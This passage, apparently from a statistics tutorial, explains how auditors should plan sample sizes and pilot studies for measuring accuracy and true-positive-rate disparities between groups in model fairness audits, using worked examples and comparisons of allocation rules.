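A yes/no outcome with mean M has variance M(1 − M) = 0.25 − (M − 0.5)², which is at most 0.25, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. An auditor with no earlier data can use 0.5 for both groups, which makes (σ₁ + σ₂)² equal to 1 and splits the sample equally between the groups.

For the share predicted positive in the census example, with a disparity of 0.093 and the tutorial's cutoff of 1.96, the total is

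n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 1 / 0.093² ≈ 907

Singh and colleagues needed 855 people when they used the rates from their test data. Knowing those rates saved 52 people, or about 6%. (Two rates that differ by 0.093 cannot both be exactly 0.5. Allowing for this lowers the bound by about 8 people.)

The bound is much more wasteful for rates near 0 or 1. If accuracy is 95% in both groups, the true variance is 0.0475 and the worst-case plan uses more than five times as many people as necessary. An auditor who is confident that accuracy is at least 80% in both groups can instead use 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 as the largest variance, which cuts the worst-case total by 36%.

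For the true positive rate, the largest variance is 0.25 divided by the prevalence. Prevalence can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the required sample size has no upper limit unless the auditor has some information about prevalence. In the diagnostic audit, with known prevalences of 50% and 20%, the worst case requires about 2,060 people, compared with 1,564 when the auditor also knows the true positive rates. If the auditor knows only that prevalence is at least 10% in each group, the total rises to about 6,200, and if the minimum is 1%, it rises to about 62,000.

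The auditor can avoid this by planning for a number of positives instead of a number of people. To detect a 10-point disparity in the diagnostic audit, 310 positives from each group are enough whatever the true positive rates are, so the auditor can keep labelling people in each group until they have found 310. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the decision to stop depends only on the labels and not on whether the model got those people right. However, the auditor does not know in advance how many people they will have to label. Here they should expect to label about 620 from A and 1,550 from B.

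### Why wrong planning values do not bias the estimate

Suppose an auditor uses outside data to choose the two sample sizes, then draws a new random sample and estimates the disparity from that sample alone. For accuracy, each sampled person in group g scores 1 with probability M_g, so the expected average of n_g scores is M_g for any n_g. Writing E for the average over repeated studies,

E[estimated disparity | n₁, n₂] = M₁ − M₂

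The right-hand side does not contain n₁ or n₂, so the estimate will still be right on average even if a bad source leads the auditor to choose 100 people instead of 1,000, or to sample mostly from the wrong group. The same holds for the true positive rate, as long as the sample includes at least one positive from each group, because given the number of positives, the model classifies each one correctly with probability equal to the true positive rate.

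The argument requires the new sample to be independent of the data used for planning. It may not apply if the auditor reuses some of the same people or merges the old results into the final estimate.

The auditor loses precision if the sample is too small or badly split, and wastes money if it is too large. The auditor should recalculate the standard error from the main study. In the example with a 5% error rate in training and 12% in use, an auditor who kept the planned variance for the final test would make the standard error a third too small. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the probability of declaring a disparity that does not exist (a Type I error) would rise from 5% to about 13%.

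### Choosing values and testing them

For accuracy or the share predicted positive, the auditor may not need outside data. If both groups' rates lie between 30% and 70%, using the worst-case variance bound with an equal split requires at most 19% more people than using the true variances with the same split. Earlier results are more useful when a rate is near 0 or 1, or when the metric is computed on only part of each group.

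The best source of group variances is a held-out test or independent audit that evaluated the current version of the model on people similar to those it will serve and reported group counts. Training results are better treated as an optimistic limit. When two credible sources disagree, it seems sensible to use the larger variances to set the total sample size and to split the sample about equally between groups, unless both sources show that the same group is much more variable.

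The auditor should then check what happens if the values are wrong. The table below shows this for the diagnostic audit, which planned to sample 556 people from A and 1,008 from B. In every row, the disparity is 10 points and half of group A has the condition. The last column gives the total sample size needed for 80% power if the auditor knew the true values and used the best split between the groups.

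| Values in use | Power with 1,564 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| As planned: true positive rates 80% and 70%, prevalence in B 20% | 80% | 1,564 |
| Prevalence in B is 30% | 88% | about 1,220 |
| Prevalence in B is 10% | 62% | about 2,510 |
| True positive rates are 90% and 80% | 91% | about 1,080 |
| True positive rates are 70% and 60% | 73% | about 1,880 |
| Rates are 70% and 60%, and prevalence in B is 10% | 56% | about 2,990 |

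Low prevalence in B does more damage than lower true positive rates, so the auditor should check prevalence first. Hospital records or a disease survey might provide it without querying the model.

If the auditor considers the last row plausible, they can either budget for 2,990 people or keep the original sample and accept that, under those conditions, it has 80% power only for a disparity of about 14 points. Neither choice is attractive if labels are expensive and a 10-point disparity would do real harm. In that case, it may be worth labelling a few people from each group before deciding on the full sample.

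## Running the pilot: size, precision and zero counts

A pilot estimates the group variances using the current version of the model and the people the audit is about. Training data and earlier audits often come from different people or an earlier version of the model. But pilots are small, so their estimates are noisy, and some pilots don't produce a usable variance.

### Drawing the sample

The pilot should use the same population, sampling method and labelling rule as the main study, and differ only in size. In both, the auditor samples each group separately. Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population before they calculate anything. This is usually the people the model will make predictions about, such as loan applicants in a lender's area. If the pilot samples whoever is easiest to reach, its prevalence and error rates may differ from those in the target population.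 Time and place matter too, as they did in the Corsight tests, so a pilot of live facial recognition filmed on one street on one day could be misleading.

Auditors can usually query the model before paying for any labels, so they may be tempted to label mostly the people it flags, who are more likely to be positive. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) sample this way in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* to check algorithms that search health records for a disease. They review the charts of all flagged patients and a random sample of the rest, then weight the sampled charts to represent the unflagged patients nobody reviewed.

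The weights are needed to avoid overestimating the true positive rate. Suppose 100 people from group B of the diagnostic audit include 20 cases, and the model finds 14 of them. An auditor who labels everyone the model flags and a quarter of the others will see, on average, 14 found cases and 1.5 missed ones. The unweighted true positive rate is about 90%, but the true rate is 70%. Counting each missed case four times corrects this. This scheme also changes the variance per labelled person, so an auditor who uses it in the pilot has to use it in the main study too.

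### From counts to standard deviations

Suppose the auditor of the diagnostic model draws 60 people at random from each group and labels them all. For the true positive rate, the auditor needs three counts from each group, shown in the first three rows below.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled | 60 | 60 |
| Really positive | 28 | 12 |
| Positives the model found | 23 | 9 |
| Prevalence | 0.47 | 0.20 |
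| True positive rate | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Estimated standard deviation | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The last figure for group B is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 0.20) = 0.97. With these standard deviations and a 10-point disparity, the sample-size formula gives about 1,450 people, close to the 1,564 it gives with the true values.

That pilot was lucky. Its estimate of the true positive rate for group B comes from only 12 people. The actual rate is 0.70, so the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 12) = 0.13, and estimates from pilots of this size will often fall anywhere from 0.44 to 0.96. The number of positives also varies, following a binomial distribution with standard deviation √(60 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 3.1, so another 60 people could easily include 8 or 16 positives.

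If the model had found 11 of the 12 cases instead of 9, the estimated standard deviation for B would have been 0.62 and the planned total about 860. The main study would have had about 56% power instead of 80%.

The delta method gives the typical size of these errors. With 60 people per group, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 15% in group A and 18% in group B. The planned total depends on the square of the sum of these two estimates, so it is typically off by about 26%. In roughly two thirds of such pilots, the auditor would plan a total between 1,200 and 2,000.

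Accuracy is easier, because every labelled person counts towards it. If the model is right for 80% of a group, 60 labelled people are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 10%.

### When the estimated variance is zero

If the model finds every positive in the pilot, the estimated true positive rate is 1 and its estimated variance is zero. The estimated variance is also zero if the model misses every positive. If the pilot contains no positives, the rate is 0/0 and the variance is undefined.

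Each person drawn from group B is a found positive with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, a missed positive with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and negative otherwise. A pilot of m people includes no missed positives with probability 0.94^m and no found positives with probability 0.86^m. Adding these counts the pilots with no positives at all twice, so their probability, 0.80^m, has to come off once:

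P(zero or undefined variance) = 0.94^m + 0.86^m − 0.80^m

For 20 people this is 0.290 + 0.049 − 0.012 = 0.33, or one pilot in three. For 60 people it is about 2%. In group A, each person has a 0.40 probability of being a found positive and a 0.10 probability of being a missed one.

| People from each group | Positives expected in B | Standard error of B's true positive rate | Zero or undefined variance in B | Zero or undefined variance in A |
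|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.23 | 33% | 12% |
| 40 | 8 | 0.16 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 60 | 12 | 0.13 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

An auditor who accepted a variance estimate of zero for group B would plan a main study of about 200 people, all from group A. Yamin points out that a zero estimate can occur in the simplest yes/no experiment, since all m results agree with probability q^m + (1 − q)^m when the outcome has rate q. For a model with 95% accuracy, this happens in 36% of pilots of 20 people. In the police face-matching test, the false positive rate for Black men was 0.4%, so a pilot of 60 Black men with one search each would have had a nearly 80% chance of recording no false positives.

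Estimates just above zero are common and nearly as harmful. Another 35% of pilots with 20 people from group B contain exactly one missed positive, as do about 9% of pilots with 60.

One remedy is to set a minimum pilot size for each group in advance. If the rarer result occurs in a share q of the group, a pilot of m people from that group contains no cases of it with probability (1 − q)^m, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/q. The minimum is then 50 people for group B, where the rarer result is a missed positive (q = 0.06), and 30 for group A. With these sizes, the auditor will probably see at least one missed positive, but one is not enough for a good estimate. To expect five from group B, the auditor has to label about 83 people.

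The auditor can also keep labelling until the pilot includes a set number of positives. Finding twelve in each group would mean labelling about 24 people from A and 60 from B, because the auditor has to label the negatives too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* mentions the same need for extra screening in calibrating an automated judge, which requires both right and wrong answers when nobody yet knows which are which.

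This rules out a pilot with no positives, but the model may still find all 12. That happens 1.4% of the time if its true positive rate is 70%, and 28% of the time if it is 90%. The method also slightly overestimates prevalence, because the last person labelled is always positive. Leaving that person out corrects the bias, so an auditor who labelled N people to find k positives should estimate prevalence as (k − 1)/(N − 1).

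The third remedy is a pseudo-count, which costs nothing. If X of m results are successes, the auditor estimates the rate as

(X + 1/2)/(m + 1)

This estimate can never be 0 or 1, so the estimated variance can never be zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses it in simulated audits of language models, which begin with 10 labelled examples from each group of answers. If 95% of a group's answers are right, all 10 will be right in 60% of pilots. With the pseudo-count, the estimated accuracy in those pilots is 10.5/11 = 0.955 and the estimated standard deviation is 0.21, close to the true 0.22.

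The adjustment works less well for the true positive rate, where m is the number of positives. Suppose 20 people from group B include 4 positives and the model finds all of them. The adjusted rate is 4.5/5 = 0.9. Dividing 0.9 × 0.1 by a prevalence of 0.2 gives a variance of 0.45, so the estimated standard deviation is 0.67. The true standard deviation is 1.02, so the main study would still be too small.

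If there are no positives, the adjusted rate is 0.5 and the adjusted prevalence is 0.5/21, which together give a standard deviation of 3.2. That number comes almost entirely from the pseudo-count, so the auditor should label more people instead of using it. The pseudo-count pulls every rate towards one half, so the auditor should use it only for planning and leave it out of the final estimate of the disparity.

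### How large the pilot should be

The published rules give very different answers, mainly because they minimise different things.

Yamin fixes the total number of people at n, puts m of them in an equally split pilot, and measures how far the final variance exceeds the Neyman minimum. The pilot's members add at most m/(4n²) to this excess, because the auditor assigned them before learning anything. The auditor uses the pilot's estimates to assign the other n − m people, and errors in those estimates add an amount proportional to 1/(n√m) in the worst case. A larger pilot raises the first amount and lowers the second. They are of the same order when m/n² equals 1/(n√m), which gives m = n^(2/3).

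The rule gives a pilot of 100 for a total sample of 1,000 and a pilot of 466 for 10,000, so larger studies use a smaller share of the sample for the pilot. Yamin proves that a pilot has to grow at this rate to keep the worst-case excess as low as possible. If the pilot's size is fixed, its variance estimates don't become more precise as the study grows, and if it takes a fixed share of the sample, it becomes needlessly large. However, the proof covers only the rate of growth, so it does not show that 100 is better than 70 or 150 when n is 1,000.

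A pilot of about √n people from a total sample of n, or roughly 32 out of 1,000, suits an auditor who wants to limit the ratio of the final variance to its minimum. Suppose the pilot has m people. If one group hardly varies, the people the pilot drew from it were mostly wasted, which raises the ratio by about m/n. If both groups vary, errors in the pilot's estimates raise the ratio by about 1/m. The two increases are equal when m = √n.

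This calculation assumes that the pilot's estimates are close to the truth, but the proof behind it gives only weak assurance of this. With a total of 1,000, the guaranteed probability that the result holds is below 16%. Yamin's worst case, in contrast, includes groups whose rate is so close to 0 or 1 that a small pilot may include no cases of the rarer outcome, which is one reason Yamin's rule requires a larger pilot.

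Rules of thumb from clinical trials recommend even smaller samples. NCSS's *Pilot Study Sample Size Rules of Thumb*, a chapter of a software manual, lists recommendations of 20 to 70 people in total for a trial with two equal groups. It also lists a stepped rule that ranges from 20 to 150, depending on the size of the effect relative to the standard deviation. All these rules are for continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, where the planner usually needs one standard deviation shared by both groups.

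An auditor measuring the true positive rate needs two standard deviations, one for each group, and each is harder to estimate than the standard deviation of blood pressure. If blood pressure is normally distributed, 70 people are enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 9%. Estimating the diagnostic model's standard deviations equally precisely would take about 190 people from group A and 265 from group B.

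| Rule | Pilot if n = 1,000 | Pilot for the diagnostic audit (n = 1,564) | What the rule limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^(2/3) (Yamin) | 100 | 136 | Worst-case excess variance |
| √n | 32 | 40 | Worst-case ratio to the minimum variance |
| Fixed clinical rules (NCSS) | 20 to 70 | 20 to 70 | Error in one standard deviation, or the combined size of pilot and trial |
| Stepped clinical rule at 80% power (NCSS) | 20 to 100 | 40 | Combined size of pilot and trial |

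About a third of pilots with 40 people, 20 from each group, would give no usable variance for group B. Yamin's rule gives 68 people from each group, which cuts that risk to about 1.5%. But the rule assumes that every person has an outcome between 0 and 1. This is true of accuracy, but for the true positive rate, 68 people from group B provide only about 14 useful results. It seems best to treat the total of 136 people as a minimum here.

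An auditor who already has a rough idea of prevalence can draw 40 people from A and 100 from B to get about 20 positives from each group. This departs from the equal pilot in Yamin's proof, but it collects more labels from the group where positives are scarce.

The auditor does not know n before the pilot, since the pilot's results help determine it. A rough guess is enough, because doubling n raises n^(2/3) by only 59%.

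Larger pilots also have a cost if the auditor throws their data away. Yamin shows that a better split can then repay the pilot only if the pilot's share of the total is at most

(σ₁ − σ₂)² / [2(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

For the diagnostic audit this limit is 7.7%, or 120 of 1,564 people, so a pilot of 136 uses slightly more people than even a perfect split could save. The limit no longer applies if the final estimate can include the pilot data. It also leaves out the pilot's use in choosing the total sample size. Yamin takes that total as fixed, but choosing it matters more in this audit than choosing the split.

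Yamin searched the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials and found that 991 (9.1%) of the 10,905 trials first registered between 2016 and 2025 reported a pilot. Informal pilots often go unmentioned, so the true share is probably higher. Most of the reported pilots helped to refine the treatment, test the logistics or calculate the sample size. Only 24 trials used a pilot to decide how to divide people between treatment and control, and none reported doing so in proportion to the estimated standard deviations.

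The registry gave a size for 399 of the pilots. The median was 300 people, the middle half ran from 100 to 1,102, and about a tenth had fewer than 30. A pilot of the median size would include about 30 positives from group B, which would serve the diagnostic audit well. A pilot with fewer than 30 people would be nearly useless for estimating the audit's variances. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that following a small pilot's estimates can even leave the main study less precise than an equal split would.

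### What a small pilot can still test

A pilot of 60 people per group has only about a 16% chance of detecting the 10-point disparity in the diagnostic audit. It is much better for finding faults in the procedure, because the auditor usually needs to see a fault only once to notice it. If 5% of records lack the test result that labellers need, a sample of 60 records has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them. If a fault affects 10% of records, even a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including one.

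Labelling is the part most worth testing. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) audited a language model that had labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not, for a study of how remote work relates to pay. The audit's two readers followed a written rule and could not see the salary. When a person could see the salary, their labels tracked pay about three times as steeply as when they could not, a difference Farahat calls suggestive but not conclusive. A fairness auditor has similar reasons to hide the model's prediction from labellers and, where possible, the person's group.

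Hiding one piece of information can also remove others. When Farahat removed whole sentences that mentioned pay, 6% to 12% of postings lost the words that showed whether the job was remote. The existing reference labels were also unreliable. Of the postings that the model seemed to have wrongly flagged as remote, 86% were remote according to their text. An auditor who discovered this during the main study might have to relabel thousands of cases.

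The pilot also shows how long each label takes, how often two labellers disagree, and what share of each group agrees to take part. If 80% of group A agrees but only 40% of group B does, the auditor has to invite twice as many people from B to get a sample of the same size, and should find out whether those who refuse differ from those who accept. If the auditor changes the labelling rule because of the pilot, the old labels may give the wrong prevalence, so the pilot cases need new labels before the auditor calculates variances from them.

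### Why the pilot's disparity should not set the sample size

The sample-size formula also needs τ, the disparity that the main study should be able to detect. The auditor should not set τ to the difference found by the pilot in the earlier example, 0.82 − 0.75 = 0.07.

With 60 people per group, the standard error of the disparity is √(0.32/60 + 1.05/60) = 0.15, larger than the true disparity of 0.10. About a quarter of such pilots would show no disparity or one in the wrong direction. The total sample size for the main study depends on 1/τ², so this noise can change it greatly. Even with the correct standard deviations, a pilot that showed a disparity of 0.25 would lead to a main study of 250 people, and one that showed 0.05 would lead to about 6,260.

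The study of 250 would have 26% power to detect the true disparity. If the auditor sizes the main study to detect the disparity the pilot shows, any overestimate leaves the main study with less than the intended 80% power. In this example, 37% of pilots would leave it with less than 50%.

Dropping the audit after a discouraging pilot makes the problem worse. If auditors went ahead only when the pilot showed a disparity in the expected direction, the pilots that led to main studies would show an average disparity of about 0.165, nearly two thirds larger than the true value. Some real disparities would also go unexamined.

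Errors in the standard deviations typically changed the total by only about 26% in this example, while an error of one standard error in the disparity can cut the total by a factor of six. As in the census example, the auditor should set τ to the smallest disparity that would matter to the people affected, and can do this before labelling anyone. An auditor who sets τ at 10 points should keep it there whether the pilot shows a disparity of 7 points or 25.

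## Choosing how far the main study should follow the pilot

The auditor should choose which disparity to look for without using the pilot, but can use the pilot's estimated standard deviations to help divide the main sample between the groups. An equal split does not use these estimates. The plug-in allocation puts them into the Neyman formula as if they were exact, giving group 1 a share s₁/(s₁ + s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the estimates for the two groups. Several other rules fall between these two.

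### One pilot and five ways to split the main study

Suppose an auditor labels ten people from each group. The model is right for all ten in group 1 and for eight in group 2. The estimated variance for group 1 is zero, so the plug-in allocation puts nobody from group 1 in the main study, and the main study cannot estimate a disparity.

The simplest fix is to set a minimum share for each group, such as 10%. Another is to use the pseudo-count from the previous section, which makes the estimated accuracies 10.5/11 and 8.5/11. The estimated standard deviations are then 0.21 and 0.42, and group 1's share is 33%.

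Yamin proposes a more cautious compromise called the conditional minimax regret rule. The auditor calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and applies the Neyman formula to the midpoints of the two intervals. With this pilot, the rule assigns 43% of the sample to group 1.

The last three columns of the table show how many more people each split needs than the best split, under three possible pairs of true accuracies.

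| Rule | Group 1's share | True rates 95% and 80% | True rates 90% and 90% | True rates 80% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| Plug-in | 0% | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| Plug-in with a 10% floor | 10% | 71% | 178% | 247% |
| Plug-in with pseudo-counts | 33% | 0.2% | 13% | 26% |
| Midpoint rule | 43% | 2.5% | 2% | 8% |

The first pair of rates would produce this exact pilot result 18% of the time, the second 7% and the third 2%. The data therefore favour the first pair, but twenty labels are too few to rule out the others. The pseudo-count is the best rule if the pilot is roughly right but does badly if it is not. The midpoint rule captures most of the possible saving in the first case and loses much less than the pseudo-count in the other two. The 10% floor prevents the main study from failing outright, but that share is far too small in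 all three cases.

### How the midpoint rule works

In this setting, regret means the amount by which a split's variance exceeds the minimum. If group 1 gets a share p, the regret is the following quantity divided by the size of the main study:

[(1 − p)σ₁ − pσ₂]² / [p(1 − p)]

The auditor does not know σ₁ and σ₂, but the pilot gives an interval for each, from L₁ to H₁ and from L₂ to H₂. For any given p, regret is largest at one of two extremes. Either group 1 is as variable as its interval allows and group 2 as steady as its interval allows, or the reverse. Raising p reduces the regret at the first extreme and increases it at the second, so the worst case is smallest when the two are equal:

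(1 − p)H₁ − pL₂ = pH₂ − (1 − p)L₁

Solving for p gives

p = (L₁ + H₁) / (L₁ + H₁ + L₂ + H₂)

which is the Neyman formula with the midpoint of each interval in place of the standard deviation. The rule is "conditional" because it considers only the standard deviations that the pilot has not ruled out, and "minimax" because it minimises the largest regret among them.

Yamin allows each of the four limits a 1.25% chance of being wrong, so all four hold at once in at least 95% of pilots. For yes/no outcomes, the limits come from exact binomial probabilities. If the model is wrong for a share q of group 1, all ten results agree with probability q¹⁰ + (1 − q)¹⁰. This falls to 1.25% when q is about 0.355, where the standard deviation is 0.48. The pilot cannot rule out a standard deviation of zero, so the interval for group 1 runs from 0 to 0.48. For group 2 it runs from 0.13 to 0.50. The midpoints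 are 0.24 and 0.32, which gives the 43% in the table. (An auditor who used ordinary exact 95% intervals for the two accuracies and converted them to standard deviations would get 41%.)

Yamin's main version of the rule uses wider intervals that are valid for any outcome between 0 and 1. With ten people per group, these intervals cover the whole possible range, from 0 to 0.5, and the rule returns an equal split. It can return an unequal split only if the pilot has at least 72 people in total. With at least 142 people in a group, that group's interval can lie wholly within the possible range, and its midpoint is then the pilot estimate. If this is true of both groups, the midpoint rule and the plug-in allocation give the same split. If either interval is cut off at 0 or 0.5, the two rules can differ, even with a much larger pilot.

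The rule also gives an upper limit on its regret, and this limit holds in at least 95% of pilots. In the ten-person example, the limit is 0.19 divided by the size of the main study. If the true rates are 95% and 80%, the minimum variance is 0.38 divided by that size, so with a pilot this small the limit still allows a variance 50% above the minimum.

### When a small pilot makes the split worse

Most research on these rules concerns experiments that randomly assign people to a treatment or a control. An auditor cannot assign people to groups, but the same algebra applies because the estimate in both settings is a difference between the averages of two independent samples, with variance σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂. The results apply directly to accuracy and the share predicted positive, but the true positive rate needs an adjustment, described below.

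Cai and Rafi work out what happens when the pilot is small and the main study very large. Suppose the pilot's estimate of σ₁/σ₂ is Z times the true ratio. Putting the plug-in share into the variance formula gives a variance proportional to

σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₁σ₂(Z + 1/Z)

The variance is at its minimum when Z is 1, where the last bracket equals 2. The bracket is larger for any other Z, so overestimating or underestimating the ratio increases the variance. An equal split gives 2σ₁² + 2σ₂², so the plug-in allocation is worse on average whenever the average of Z + 1/Z is greater than σ₁/σ₂ + σ₂/σ₁.

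With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people in total, the plug-in allocation does worse than an equal split if the true ratio is between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 people, this range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.23. The range is wider for outcomes with occasional extreme values, which make the standard deviation harder to estimate. For one strongly skewed distribution (chi-squared with one degree of freedom), it is 0.49 to 2.22 with 20 people and 0.64 to 1.61 with 50.

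Accuracy cannot have extreme values in the usual sense, but rare errors have the same effect. Cai and Rafi show that for larger pilots of m people the range is roughly 1 ± √(K/m), where K depends on each group's kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare, distant values:

K = (kurtosis₁ + kurtosis₂ − 2)/4

For a yes/no outcome with rate M, the kurtosis is 1/[M(1 − M)] − 3, which is 1 at a rate of 50%, 3.25 at 80% and 18 at 95%. If the model is right for 95% of the group it serves better, then by this approximation a plug-in allocation based on a pilot of 100 people beats an equal split only when accuracy in the other group is below about 92%. At 92%, even a perfect split would save only about 1% of the sample.

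Cai and Rafi also found that in the first ten completed experiments in the American Economic Association's registry, the treatment and control groups often had very similar variances. Blackwell and colleagues were more optimistic, arguing in 2022 that the plug-in allocation can work well even with small pilots. Cai and Rafi reply that the theory behind that claim assumes the pilot's size grows without limit, and that the supporting simulations use only normally distributed data. Their reply seems right for audits, because a model that rarely makes mistakes produces data that are far from normally distributed.

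Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, give an exact condition for a design whose final estimate uses both waves. They also assume normal data. For two groups and a pilot of m people, two-stage allocation is at least as precise as equal sampling if

(average of Z) × (1 + 2/m) ≤ (σ₁/σ₂ + σ₂/σ₁)/2

With normal data and equal pilot groups, the average of Z is half the average of Z + 1/Z, so this condition is Cai and Rafi's with an extra factor of 1 + 2/m. The factor arises because the estimator measures the main-study results against a noisy pilot average. Solving the two conditions gives the smallest total pilot size at which following the estimates stops doing harm on average.

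| True ratio of standard deviations | Final estimate from the main study only | Final estimate from both waves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 226 | 664 |
| 1.25 | 46 | 124 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 |

These are break-even points, so the auditor gains nothing at the sizes shown. At a ratio of 1.1 there is almost nothing to gain at any size, since an equal split needs only 0.2% more people than the best split. The figures are also too low for yes/no outcomes with rates near 0 or 1. In practice, a pilot helps with the split when one standard deviation is at least one and a half times the other, and a smaller pilot is enough to detect a difference that large.

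### Simulated losses for each rule

Yamin compared the rules using simulated data based on four published field experiments. These studied deworming in schools, employers' responses to résumés, incentives to collect HIV test results, and reference letters for jobseekers. They provided nine designs: seven with two arms, one with five arms, and one with two arms that also sampled men and women separately. For each design, Yamin drew 500 pilots at each of four sizes, from 30 to 500 people in total.

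The résumé experiment is the closest to a fairness audit. It compared how often employers called back applicants with White-sounding and Black-sounding names, and callbacks were rare in both groups. The table shows the percentage by which each rule's average variance exceeded the minimum. It includes three compromises from Cai and Rafi. One uses an equal split unless a statistical test finds that the variances differ, and the other two pull the plug-in allocation towards an equal split by different formulas.

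| Rule | Pilot of 30 | Pilot of 100 | Pilot of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Plug-in | infinite | infinite | 1.14 |
| Plug-in with a 10% floor | 65.44 | 7.89 | 1.14 |
| Test for unequal variances first | 0.96 | 2.15 | 1.31 |
| Additive pull towards an equal split | 29.21 | 3.45 | 0.57 |
| Exponential pull towards an equal split | 1.40 | 2.39 | 0.92 |
| Midpoint rule, general intervals | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
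| Midpoint rule, exact yes/no intervals | 1.52 | 2.10 | 0.95 |

The infinite losses arose because, in at least one of the 500 pilots, every outcome in one arm was the same, so the plug-in rule gave that arm no main-study sample and Yamin counted the variance as infinite. A real experimenter would notice this and do something else, so the version with a floor is a fairer comparison. With a pilot of 30, that version still needed 65% more people than the best split.

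With the general intervals, the midpoint rule was at most 0.09 percentage points worse than the default split in each of the nine designs. The rule did worse with the exact yes/no intervals in the résumé experiment. These intervals are narrower, so the rule leaves the equal split sooner, and with 100 people in the pilot its loss was two and a half times that of an equal split. For an auditor measuring accuracy, choosing the exact intervals because they make better use of small samples is a mistake if the two standard deviations are close, as they were here.

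The choice among sensible rules made little difference. In the résumé experiment, an equal split was equivalent to losing 8 people from a main study of 1,000, and the midpoint rule with a pilot of 250 reduced this loss to about 5. None of the seven two-arm designs could have gained more than 0.84%. Singh and Chunara (2023), in *Measures of Disparity and their Efficient Estimation*, also find that sampling groups equally usually does well when the auditor has no prior information about them.

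### Starting from known prevalence

For the true positive rate, an equal split is often the wrong starting point, because each group's standard deviation also depends on the group's prevalence, P. If the auditor knows P from medical records but not the true positive rate, the standard deviation could be anything from 0 to 0.5/√P. The midpoint formula works with any such intervals, and here it makes each group's sample size proportional to 1/√P.

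In the diagnostic audit, with prevalences of 50% and 20%, this gives group A

(1/√0.5) / (1/√0.5 + 1/√0.2) = 39%

The best share is 36%. The 39% split requires no pilot and needs only 0.4% more people than the best split, while an equal split needs 8% more.

The pilot of 60 people from each group barely changes this split. Exact intervals for its two true positive rates, combined with the known prevalences, still give group A a 39% share. The pilot's labels help set the total sample size and test the procedure, but they don't help choose the split.

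The same method works for the other metrics that use only part of each group. For precision, P is the share predicted positive, which the auditor can usually find by querying the model, without labels. For the false positive rate, P is the share whose true label is negative.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the best allocation depends on which comparisons the auditor cares about. If every pair matters equally, each group's variance appears in the same number of comparisons, so the best sample size for each group is proportional to its standard deviation, as it is for two groups. If k groups are each compared with one reference group, the reference group's standard deviation is multiplied by √k when setting its sample size.

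An auditor may instead want a reliable estimate for whichever group the model serves worst. If the auditor doesn't know which group that is, it is reasonable to make the largest standard error as small as possible. This requires the same standard error in every group, so σ_g²/n_g must be equal across groups and the sample sizes must be proportional to the variances. When all the accuracies are above 50%, the groups with the lowest accuracy get the largest samples.

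The table works this out for four groups with accuracies of 95%, 90%, 80% and 80%.

| Aim | Best shares, in that order | Extra people with equal samples |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 17%, 23%, 30%, 30% | 5% |
| Each group against the first | 26%, 20%, 27%, 27% | 1% |
| Smallest possible largest standard error | 10%, 20%, 35%, 35% | 40% |

Equal samples do well for the first two aims and badly for the third. The earlier advice to enlarge the reference group assumes equal variances, and with four groups it would give that group 37% of the sample. But auditors often choose the majority group as the reference, and the model may well be most accurate for that group. If so, its lower variance offsets the extra weight. In the second row, the 37% share would need 7% more people than the best allocation, so equal samples are better.

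Having more groups increases both the possible benefit and the risk, because the same pilot must be used to estimate more standard deviations. In simulations with four groups, Lin and colleagues gave one group a standard deviation five times that of the others and fixed the total at 500 observations. With a pilot of 8, two per group, the two-stage design's total squared error was more than double that of equal sampling. The error was 12% lower than under equal sampling with a pilot of 12, and 32% lower with a pilot of 28, out of a possible 43%. With ten groups whose standard deviations ranged from 1 to 5, the two-stage design's error was 11% higher than under equal sampling with a pilot of 50 and 7% lower with a pilot of 110. These differences in standard deviation are large and the data were normal, so an audit of accuracy would usually have less to gain.

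Yamin's two larger designs show the same pattern. The midpoint formula doesn't apply to them, but the auditor can find the split with the smallest worst-case regret numerically, using R and Python code that Yamin has published. The default split in the table below is the split the rule gives when the pilot provides no information.

| Design and rule | Pilot of 30 | Pilot of 100 | Pilot of 250 | Pilot of 500 |
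|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arms: default split | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Five arms: plug-in | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.41 |
| Five arms: minimax regret, exact intervals | 1.82 | 1.21 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Two arms by gender: default split | 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.59 |
| Two arms by gender: plug-in | 72.13 | 26.01 | 9.27 | 3.86 |
| Two arms by gender: minimax regret, general intervals | 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.38 | 2.94 |

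The exact intervals did poorly in the résumé experiment but well in the five-arm design, presumably because the standard deviations differed more there. In the design with separate samples of men and women, the plug-in allocation did not beat the default until the pilot reached 500 people, and few fairness audits could run a pilot that large.

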